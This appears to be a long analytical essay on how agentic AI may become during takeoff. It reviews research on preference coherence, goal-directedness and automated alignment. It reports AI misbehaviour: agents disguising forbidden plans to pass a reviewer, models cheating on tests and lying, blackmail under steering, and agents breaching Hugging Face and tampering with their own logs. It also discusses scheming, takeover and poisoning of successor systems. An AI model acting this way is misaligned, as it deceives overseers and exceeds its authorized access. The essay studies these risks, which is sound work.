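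In one scenario, AI systems develop goals of their own while they are still weak. The reader's deliberately silly example is a language model that wants to write romance more than anything else. It understands what training is, and it would take over the world if it could. Since it can't, it mostly tries to work out when it is outside training and then steers its answers towards romance. When its developers retrain it, they get a different quirk, such as repeatedly asking people for cryptocurrency. They have to throw away 20% of its output, so they have a commercial reason to study the problem even if they don't believe in catastrophic risk.

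In the other, AI takes over more and more of the economy without being very agentic. Its alignment problems are the familiar ones of exploiting flaws in how developers score it, or following instructions less well than it could. Nothing with obvious, near-human agency appears until the very end. The reader thought that commercial work on such problems might do little to prevent a catastrophe, and that research priorities in this world would be much the same as in a fast takeoff.

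The economy could grow at the same pace in both worlds. But the intermediate period might end early in the world with the romance-loving model, while in the other it would last almost the whole takeoff.

### Three ways agency could follow capability

Suppose agency were scored from 0 to 100, and a system scoring 90 counted as close to the ideal-agent limit. The table gives invented scores for the six doublings of capability in the earlier example.

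| Capability | Steady rise | Late jump | No convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 4 | 30 |
| 8 | 45 | 6 | 35 |
| 16 | 60 | 8 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 75 | 10 | 38.8 |
| 64 | 90 | 90 | 39.4 |

If agency rises steadily with each doubling of capability, the length of the period depends on how fast it rises. At 15 points per doubling, AI reaches 90 after six doublings, which takes three years at *q* = 1. At 7.5 points per doubling, it needs twelve doublings, which takes six years at the same *q*. The slower rate matters far more if capability grows slowly. It lengthens the period from 10 years to about 91 years at *q* = 0.5, but only from 15 months to 17 months at *q* = 1.5.

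A late jump can produce a period of the same length, but people would get much less warning that it was ending. When capability is at 32, the system scores only 10 for agency. Nearly all the change happens in the last doubling, which takes 41 months at *q* = 0.5, six months at *q* = 1 and about four weeks at *q* = 1.5. The jump also need not come at a capability of 64. If a new training method causes it, it could come at 8 or at 500, and forecasting capability would not help anyone predict when.

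If agency levels off, AI would remain loosely agentic even if its capability grew a thousandfold, so the formula gives no end point for the period in which AI is far from the ideal agent. That period would end only if people set out to build a different kind of system.

Early evidence can't easily distinguish these cases. At a capability of 2, the system that never converges is the most agentic of the three, and at 4 it is as agentic as the one that rises steadily. A rising trend among today's models is therefore only weak evidence that AI is approaching the ideal, and a flat trend would not rule out a late jump.

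### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

The best evidence for a steady rise comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time by answering with a single letter. A model may pick an option just because it comes first, so they showed pairs in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

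They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ(x)* and a variance *σ²(x)*, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{s}\right),\qquad s^2=\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is one unit better on average and both variances are 0.5, for example, the language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If its choices followed no consistent ranking, utilities fitted to some of them would predict the rest badly. The predictions got steadily better as models got larger.

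Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, the circular preferences that money pumps exploit. The largest models had cycles in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random between each pair. Larger models also came closer to the expected utility formula, which values a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

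The fitted utilities also partly predicted the models' answers to open-ended questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked, for example, which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is a clear sign of consistency, but an ideal agent would name that option every time.

In the same study, larger models discounted future money in a way that is arguably more like people and less like the ideal agent. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. The answers of larger models fitted a hyperbolic discount curve better and an exponential one worse. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that large models give considerable weight to the future. But hyperbolic discounting also makes preferences change as time passes. Suppose an agent divides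 the value of money by one plus the number of years it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, because the later sum is worth only $750 to it. If both payments are ten years further off, they are worth about $91 and $125, so it prefers to wait for the $1,500. After ten years, it will change its mind and prefer the $1,000. An agent that discounts exponentially never reverses its preferences this way.

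The study measured what models choose when asked one question at a time, not whether they pursue their top-ranked outcomes while doing a job. It also averaged over both orders of the options. This is a sensible way to find an underlying preference, but it leaves out a real inconsistency, because the order would make no difference to an ideal agent.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that a good fit shows much. They cited a common view among philosophers that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took some of the statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most attractive, by varying whatever made it worth choosing. In an invented example, a statement about an endangered species might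 range from a slightly slower decline to a full recovery across its old range. After checks by people and by another AI model, 100 ladders remained.

They compared each version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one against the same statement. Their main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of comparison statements for which the rate never falls from the weakest of the seven versions to the strongest. Rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% would fail because of the dip from 50% to 48%.

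The average across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, meaning time to work through the question before answering. Nano is the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models, and Mini is the next smallest.

| Model | Strict monotonicity without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
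| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Coherence in this sense does not consistently increase with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning raised the score in five of the six models, and did so substantially in the GPT-5.4 family. Ajayi and colleagues warn that the size comparison is confounded because companies often make small models by distillation, which trains them on the outputs of larger ones. They suggest that distillation itself might make a model's values more coherent.

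Their measure also has a weakness that affects the ranking of models. A sequence passes if the win rate never falls, even if it never changes. A model that always chooses the ladder statement over some comparison, however weak the version, therefore gets a perfect score without responding to the difference between versions. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average win rates were notably flat. With reasoning on, it had the highest score for strict monotonicity but the smallest share of sequences with a statistically reliable upward trend, 58%. The base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained only to predict text, had such a trend in 87% of sequences but passed the strict test in only 10%. So it's safer to conclude that size alone doesn't determine the result than to rely on the ranking.

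### Whether models use the abilities they have

A system could have perfectly consistent preferences and make little effort to satisfy them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure that effort separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

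$$GD=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

*R*<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average performance, *R*<sub>random</sub> is how well it would do by acting at random, and *R*<sub>full</sub> is how well it could do if it fully used its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, and random stacking gives 15 cm. A model that could build 18 cm but builds 17 cm has a goal-directedness of 2/3. A less capable model that builds 16 cm scores 1 if that is the most it could build.

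The hard part is estimating *R*<sub>full</sub>. To do this, Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three to five blocks and split each task into parts. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured as carefully during the larger task.

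"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but did not make it fully goal-directed.

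A model's ability did not fully predict how goal-directed it was. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a given arrangement of blocks almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the arrangement. Models ranked roughly the same across the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model.

Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard a model works towards the goal in its instructions. They point out that companies may also have trained these models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model that skips measurements could then be competently pursuing brevity, which would make it more goal-directed than its score suggests. The results are also old. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models but could not test them systematically, because those models kept inventing the simulated world's responses.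 Today's models are far better at long tasks and might well measure the blocks properly.

### Whether models fail the same way twice

An ideal agent with the wrong goal would fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail in that way or by doing something different each time. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

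$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

$$\text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The next table shows both for four invented models. The right answer is 10, and each model gives its two answers equally often.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
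|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 and 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11 and 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 9.5 and 11 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 90% |

The model that answers 9.5 and 11 is better than the one that answers 11 and 13. Its error is an eighth as large, and its answers vary less. But its error-incoherence is 90% instead of 20%, because its bias has shrunk more than its variance. Error-incoherence measures the share of the error that comes from variance, not the size of the error.

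Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. For software repairs, they looked at which automatic tests each repair passed.

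In every setting, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Its relation to model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy.

They also trained small models to imitate a simple optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they improved more at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably. If the same holds for more general systems, AI could acquire roughly the right goals well before it pursues any goal as steadily as an ideal agent would.

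Averaging several answers makes a model more consistent, because it divides the variance by the number of answers while leaving the bias the same. For the model in the last row of the table, averaging nine answers would reduce variance's share of the error from 90% to 50%. But an AI acting in the world often can't undo its actions, so it can't try an action nine times and take the average.

The study grew out of a small survey that its co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Some of his acquaintances drew up a list of 60 machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which he described as how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. He concluded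 that building AGI is unlikely to lead to superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and listed good reasons for caution. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have found the plans of clever creatures harder to recognize, in which case a crow could seem less coherent than a sea anemone merely because people understand less of what it does. An entity can also become more effective while becoming less coherent. If its capability grows tenfold while the share it applies coherently halves, it applies five times as much capability to its goals. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the good faith of the arguments but judged them too weak to support his conclusions.

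### Objections to the measure of incoherence

The newer study met stronger criticism, much of it about the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a LessWrong forum user, imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of its error would be variance, so it would count as extremely incoherent, even though its answers would be almost perfect. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as very coherent. Others pointed out that good play sometimes requires randomness, as in rock-paper-scissors, so varied behaviour isn't necessarily a sign of confusion.

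Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model with almost no bias would be much safer, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would vary from moment to moment and from copy to copy. This answers the question about safety, but it doesn't make "incoherence" a more suitable word. Most people would consider a system that almost always hits its target close to an ideal agent, whatever its rare misses look like. Hägele and colleagues have since accepted the point about terminology. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence" for the measure, but the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

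RobertM also complained that the study assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well while people are watching so that they can pursue another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that scheming easily fits the framework as a form of bias, since a schemer consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want. The formula does count scheming as bias, but the experiments could hardly have detected it, because a schemer would make the same ordinary mistakes as any other model during testing and show its bias only afterwards.

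RobertM also disputed the paper's summary of its results, arguing that it emphasized the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, though in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. Sohl-Dickstein said that the right summary depends on how one weighs the experiments, since error-incoherence rose clearly with intelligence in the survey and in the imitation of an optimizer, but results for language models were mixed. Neither clear result is much evidence about how large language models fail, because the survey recorded people's impressions and the optimizer experiment used small models on an artificial task. In the revised blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues describe the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which seems right.

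The finding that error-incoherence rises with longer reasoning is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. Models both reason longer and guess more on harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain the trend. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing attempts at the same question, split at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts had similar accuracy but substantially higher error-incoherence.

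A critic on LessWrong proposed another explanation that fits these results equally well. A short argument may make only one or two possible answers look plausible, while a long one can make a case for nearly any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the nature of the question, and the result would be weak evidence about the models.

Another experiment in the study also suggests that long reasoning is not the cause. Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning by itself caused error-incoherence, error-incoherence should have risen. It seems more likely that a model reasons for an unusually long time when it is already struggling with the problem. If so, inconsistency during the intermediate period may shrink as models get better at hard tasks.

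*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a different objection, that the measure adds together at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, the total could stay level for years while one kind disappeared and another grew.

### Why the findings do not contradict each other

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with scale, and Ajayi and colleagues found that it doesn't. Their results differ partly because Ajayi and colleagues used a harder test. In Mazeika and colleagues' test, three outcomes picked at random from 500 will often be far apart, and a fairly noisy model can rank a pet parrot, a war and a cure for a disease without contradicting itself. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, neighbouring versions on a ladder are close together, and one mistake in six steps is enough to fail. If a model got each step right 92% of the time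 and its mistakes were independent, it would pass the whole sequence about 61% of the time, close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found.

The same models also did very well when Ajayi and colleagues showed them two options from one ladder side by side. Both versions of Claude Opus 4.6 chose the better option more than 98% of the time. But their choices did not always match that ranking when they compared each option with something else. Preferences can therefore be consistent enough to produce few cycles and a good statistical fit, and still be unreliable when the options are nearly equal.

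The other two studies measured things other than preferences. Everitt and colleagues gave models a goal and measured their effort toward it. Hägele and colleagues compared models' answers with known right answers and looked at the pattern of mistakes. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, just as a person can know exactly what they want from a career but change their mind about two similar job offers, prepare too little for an interview, and make a different arithmetic mistake every time they work out the salary.

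People also mean different things when they call an agent coherent. Some mean that it has a simple aim, like a thermostat, and others mean that its parts don't work against each other. A large company is less coherent than a thermostat in the first sense because it pursues many aims, but its departments may not be working against each other. Under expected utility theory, an agent can care about any number of things, as long as it trades them off consistently. Critics suspect that the 2023 survey mixed these meanings, which would help explain why the raters disagreed so much about coherence.

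None of the four studies measured whether AI pursues stable goals across situations and over time, which is the property that would end the intermediate period. Their results are compatible with all three columns of the invented table. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found looks most like a steady rise, but it could level off, and the other studies don't rule out a jump.

### Longer tasks

There is a more general argument that agency has to come with capability. To solve a new and difficult problem, a system has to divide it into parts, work on each, notice mistakes and still be solving the original problem at the end. AI companies want systems that can do this for days or weeks, so they have to make their systems more coherent, whether or not increasing model size would be enough.

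The argument is convincing about persistence within a task, because the growing length of the tasks that AI completes is good evidence that models keep working towards one aim for longer. But a model can finish a long job, as with the translation of Bun, without having a goal that continues after the job is done.

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, expect models to become more coherent in this wider sense too. They point out that developers already train for consistency directly, for example by teaching a model to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. Long tasks should also push models toward coherence, because they involve many setbacks, and a model needs a stable way of deciding whether to keep trying, change its approach or ask for help. But they also report that the character of today's models still drifts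 over long conversations and long agentic tasks.

Some of the experiments Jhaveri and colleagues describe show how much behaviour can change while the goal stays the same. In one, other researchers altered a model's internal activity in a direction associated with desperation. The share of test runs in which it resorted to blackmail rose from 22% to 72%, though it had learned nothing new about its situation. In an experiment of their own, Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected answers from the model Gemma 3 27B, and the rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. They call their own results preliminary.

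The rejected answers are weaker evidence for loose agency than the desperation experiment, because a model with the goal of passing has good reason to cheat once it learns that its honest answers keep failing. That experiment is harder to explain this way, because an agent that simply chose the best means to a fixed goal would not change its choice without new information. But the researchers had to intervene inside the model to produce the effect, and Jhaveri and colleagues say that naturally arising states tend to be weaker.

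Hägele and colleagues note that a language model is not an optimizer until developers train it to act as one, so much heavier training on the outcomes of tasks could cause a late, sudden jump in how agent-like AI is. Companies will also try to train away drift if they find that it makes long tasks fail, and the intermediate period could end abruptly when they succeed, however capable AI is by then.

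## What can be decided before AI comes close to an ideal agent

How long AI stays loosely agentic is a poor guide to how much that period matters. Loosely agentic systems used for only three months could design their successors and pass on a flaw that nobody ever finds. Loosely agentic AI could also be in use for thirty years and make people much richer, while all the danger comes from the systems that replace it.

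Takeoff speed affects how important the period is, but more for some kinds of event than for others. Some disasters become more likely the longer people live with a dangerous technology, while others are a risk each time AI advances, however long the advance takes. The table uses invented risks to compare the ten-year and fifteen-month periods from the earlier example, which both contain six doublings of capability.

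| Chance of something irreversible | Over ten years | Over fifteen months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in each year | 18% | 2.5% |
| 5% at each doubling of capability | 26% | 26% |

Terrorists getting hold of a suitable model might be a yearly risk, while a risk at each doubling might be that a company hands its research over to a new system with a hidden flaw. A company in a hurry is probably more likely to miss such a flaw, and if so, this risk would be greater over the shorter period.

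Many opportunities can also fall within a short time. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is a reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning by two outsiders who did not fully accept it. On this reasoning, a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments have something concrete to respond to. One reader guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research. At that rate, a fifteen-month takeoff would be worth as much as twelve and a half years of preparation before takeoff, provided researchers could keep up.

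### AI that does the alignment research

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building what he called a minimum viable product, an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to help align a more capable one. This is a less ambitious goal than solving alignment once and for all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, defends a version of this plan in which the AI safely does all kinds of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building this AI is probably much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and can't be harder, because an aligned superintelligence would itself be such a researcher.

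The plan is safest while AI is useful enough to help but not yet able to do catastrophic harm. Carlsmith calls this range of capability a sweet spot. People can lower the bottom of the range by learning to get good research out of weaker systems, and raise the top with better monitoring and containment. The time AI spends in the range is the same integral as before, taken from the bottom to the top. The next table uses an assumed range, from a capability of 8 to 32.

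| Months | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 8 to 32 | 49 | 12 | 3.1 |
| Extra if the range starts at 4 | 14.3 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra if the range ends at 64 | 40.6 | 6 | 0.9 |

Getting useful research out of weaker AI gains much more time than containing stronger AI for one more doubling if growth is faster than exponential, but much less if growth is slow. The time between generations could also leave very few systems in the range. In the four-month steps described earlier, capability went from 5.5 to 13 to 40, so only one system would fall between 8 and 32.

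Three months may be enough for a lot of research, because AI can work much faster than people. Carlsmith therefore hopes that automated alignment research could keep pace with automated capabilities research. But he thinks attempting this during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, and wants developers to hold capabilities back to make time. People also need time to check the work. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI for safety as it improves. Checking everything the AI does slows the work down, but checking less gives the AI the power to take over.

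Companies and governments might also lengthen the takeoff on purpose. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and five others have proposed interventions that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that on the faster path there will be no single AGI moment, and so no clear gap in which an AI researcher could solve alignment first. This is a good objection to any plan that relies on such a gap, but a weaker one to Carlsmith's range, which can exist even if progress is perfectly smooth. Without a gap, though, alignment research would have to compete with every other use of the same models.

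These AI researchers might or might not be loosely agentic. Carlsmith points out that alignment research has a long-term goal, but an AI could contribute by doing limited tasks with short-term targets. He also describes the opposite view, that any AI capable of serious science at the level of top humans will begin to reflect on what it really wants, and will then scheme. If that view is right, AI would leave the intermediate period at about the time it became useful enough to align its successors.

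In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that nobody knew in advance whether language models would stay aligned under much heavier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which might make them agentic and deceptive. Early on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on software tests, and o3 lied a lot. Even so, Leike thinks alignment looks increasingly solvable.

### What automated researchers can do so far

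In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures that people can already measure, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user even when the user is wrong. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model, and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

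The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

Going from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which favours methods that help on every benchmark. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3, and a method gets zero if there is any benchmark it doesn't improve.

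For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and usually still worked when another AI probed the model's behaviour in longer conversations. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so agents can try far more ideas for the same money.

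Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but a few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from these 39 attempts.

Each attempt began in a fresh session, with a memory file listing what the agent had already tried. Much of the project's continuity therefore came from files and instructions. This supports Carlsmith's suggestion that AI can do useful alignment research without long-term goals of its own, at least where a benchmark can measure success.

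*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on questions that had no benchmark. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and computers for experiments. The original authors then graded the two resulting papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

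The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses resembled the human authors', but they dismissed these after tests on small or artificial datasets and settled for weak negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed after five. When AI reviewers rejected the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both left more than half of their credit unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, failed in much the same ways.

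Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Opus 5. But the model they originally tested did very well in Chen and colleagues' study, so the difference in results is probably due to the tasks.

Some of the failures, such as drifting from instructions, are also what we would expect from a loosely agentic system. If good research requires persistence that these agents lack, training them to be better researchers might also end the intermediate period. But poor judgement about evidence could explain much of this behaviour, and the study's coauthors disagreed about the cause.

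Alignment relies heavily on open-ended judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI even if none of the research agents is scheming. Developers can't safely test a very capable AI by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it proves. People often misjudge this, and an AI trained to earn their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

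Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. All three will be wrong one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but they could all be wrong as often as one time in ten if they share a mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more shared errors than human research, because the agents have the same training and often the same weights. Loosely agentic AI could therefore determine the outcome through mistakes alone, while everyone believed alignment had succeeded.

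### Influence on later systems

AI also affects its successors outside safety research. It writes much of the code used to develop them, generates training data, and helps researchers decide what to try next. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. A system with a stable goal might do this deliberately to pass the goal on, but a loosely agentic one could do it by accident. For instance, it might favour training examples that resemble its own answers and so pass on a habit that nobody measures.

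In another experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change the model only by creating training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. After training on these, the early version scored 65% on an AI-run audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. So a weaker AI can improve a stronger one's behaviour with little training data, but the audit covered only failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

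In the main experiment, about 74% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own answers, which could preserve flaws that the scoring missed. The agents' ideas also varied little. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, so a weakness in that technique would affect nearly all of them.

Whether such influence is decisive depends on how long it lasts. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Later training that erases the improvements might also erase accidental flaws, but it could reinforce a flaw that earns a higher score. Mistakes in code and safety tests can outlast any one model. Chan and colleagues add that people may lose the expertise to find such problems as they do less AI research. A flaw could then become permanent even if no AI tries to protect it.

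### Catastrophe without a stable goal

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were meant to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. An agent could do all of this without having a goal that outlasts its task. Although this incident was not a catastrophe, similar behaviour by agents with access to more dangerous systems could do irreversible harm before anyone stopped them.

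Misuse requires even less of the AI, because a person provides the goal. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. They also worry that a state could use AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, or that leaders who automate government would need fewer people to cooperate. An AI without stable goals of its own might suit such leaders well, because it would have no lasting aim that conflicted with theirs.

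A longer period gives people more opportunities for misuse, but also more time to build defences. In the first table, the fifteen-month period would be as dangerous overall as the ten-year one if its yearly risk were about 15%, more than seven times the original figure. The risk could be that high if AI made it easy to design pathogens long before countermeasures were ready. This is less likely in cybersecurity, where Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI.

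### The case that the decisive systems come later

People who focus on strongly agentic AI can accept that earlier systems may do great harm and still deny that those systems will determine the outcome. Taking control of the world and keeping it would be a long project, and people and other AIs would resist. An AI would have to hide its intentions, gather resources, stop its developers from retraining it, and ensure that its successors continued the project. A system whose aims changed from one conversation to the next would be very unlikely to succeed. On this view, people can recover from the mistakes of loosely agentic AI, so the decisive systems are the first ones that have stable goals and can prevent people from correcting them.

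The argument is strong when applied to AI takeover. Carlsmith likewise thinks that scheming requires an AI that understands its situation, makes plans and has long-term goals. The claim that people can recover from everything else is much less convincing. A sufficiently lethal pandemic would be irreversible even if nobody was in control afterwards. A small group could also use an AI without long-term goals to take power, because the group would supply the goals. And developers have to find mistakes before they can correct them.

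A better reason to focus on later systems, even if earlier ones do the research, is that the earlier systems' work is valuable only if it helps align the strongly agentic AI that follows. Carlsmith himself expects superintelligence to bring new problems. This makes it harder to infer from the importance of the earlier period which research people should do. People might need experiments to make the first AIs that do research trustworthy, while those AIs might need a theory of ideal agents to do their job. Theory could therefore be just as valuable even if loosely agentic AI is decisive.

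### Evidence that would favour each side

The case for the intermediate period would be stronger if AI agents started to produce good open-ended research while still showing no stable goals from one task to the next. It would also be stronger if a weaker AI could align a much stronger one and the improvement survived later training. The existing experiment is a modest start, because Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the index that Chen and colleagues used. If research ability improved only in models that also kept their goals across tasks, the systems able to align their successors would probably arrive after the period had ended.

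Developers could test how long an AI's influence on its successors lasts by giving it a harmless quirk, letting it help train several generations, and checking whether the latest one still has the quirk. If the quirk soon disappeared, that would support the view that people can undo early mistakes. If it survived normal training, even systems in use for only a few months could have lasting effects. Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face would be more informative if investigators reported whether the agents' efforts stopped when the task ended or continued in later tasks.

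A long run without obvious failures would be weaker evidence than it seems because, if Bowkis and colleagues are right, a serious error in automated alignment research could look exactly like success. A better test would be to plant known flaws in a model, and in research on its safety, and count how many the automated researchers find. If they missed many, people would have good reason to worry about handing over the work to them. A high success rate would be encouraging, but only for the kinds of flaw that people already know how to plant.

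## Whether findings carry over between today's systems and near-ideal agents

Experiments and theory both depend on whether a finding or method that holds for one kind of system also holds for another. Experimenters have to reason from current models to more agentic successors, and theorists from the ideal agent to real machines.

### AI built by known methods

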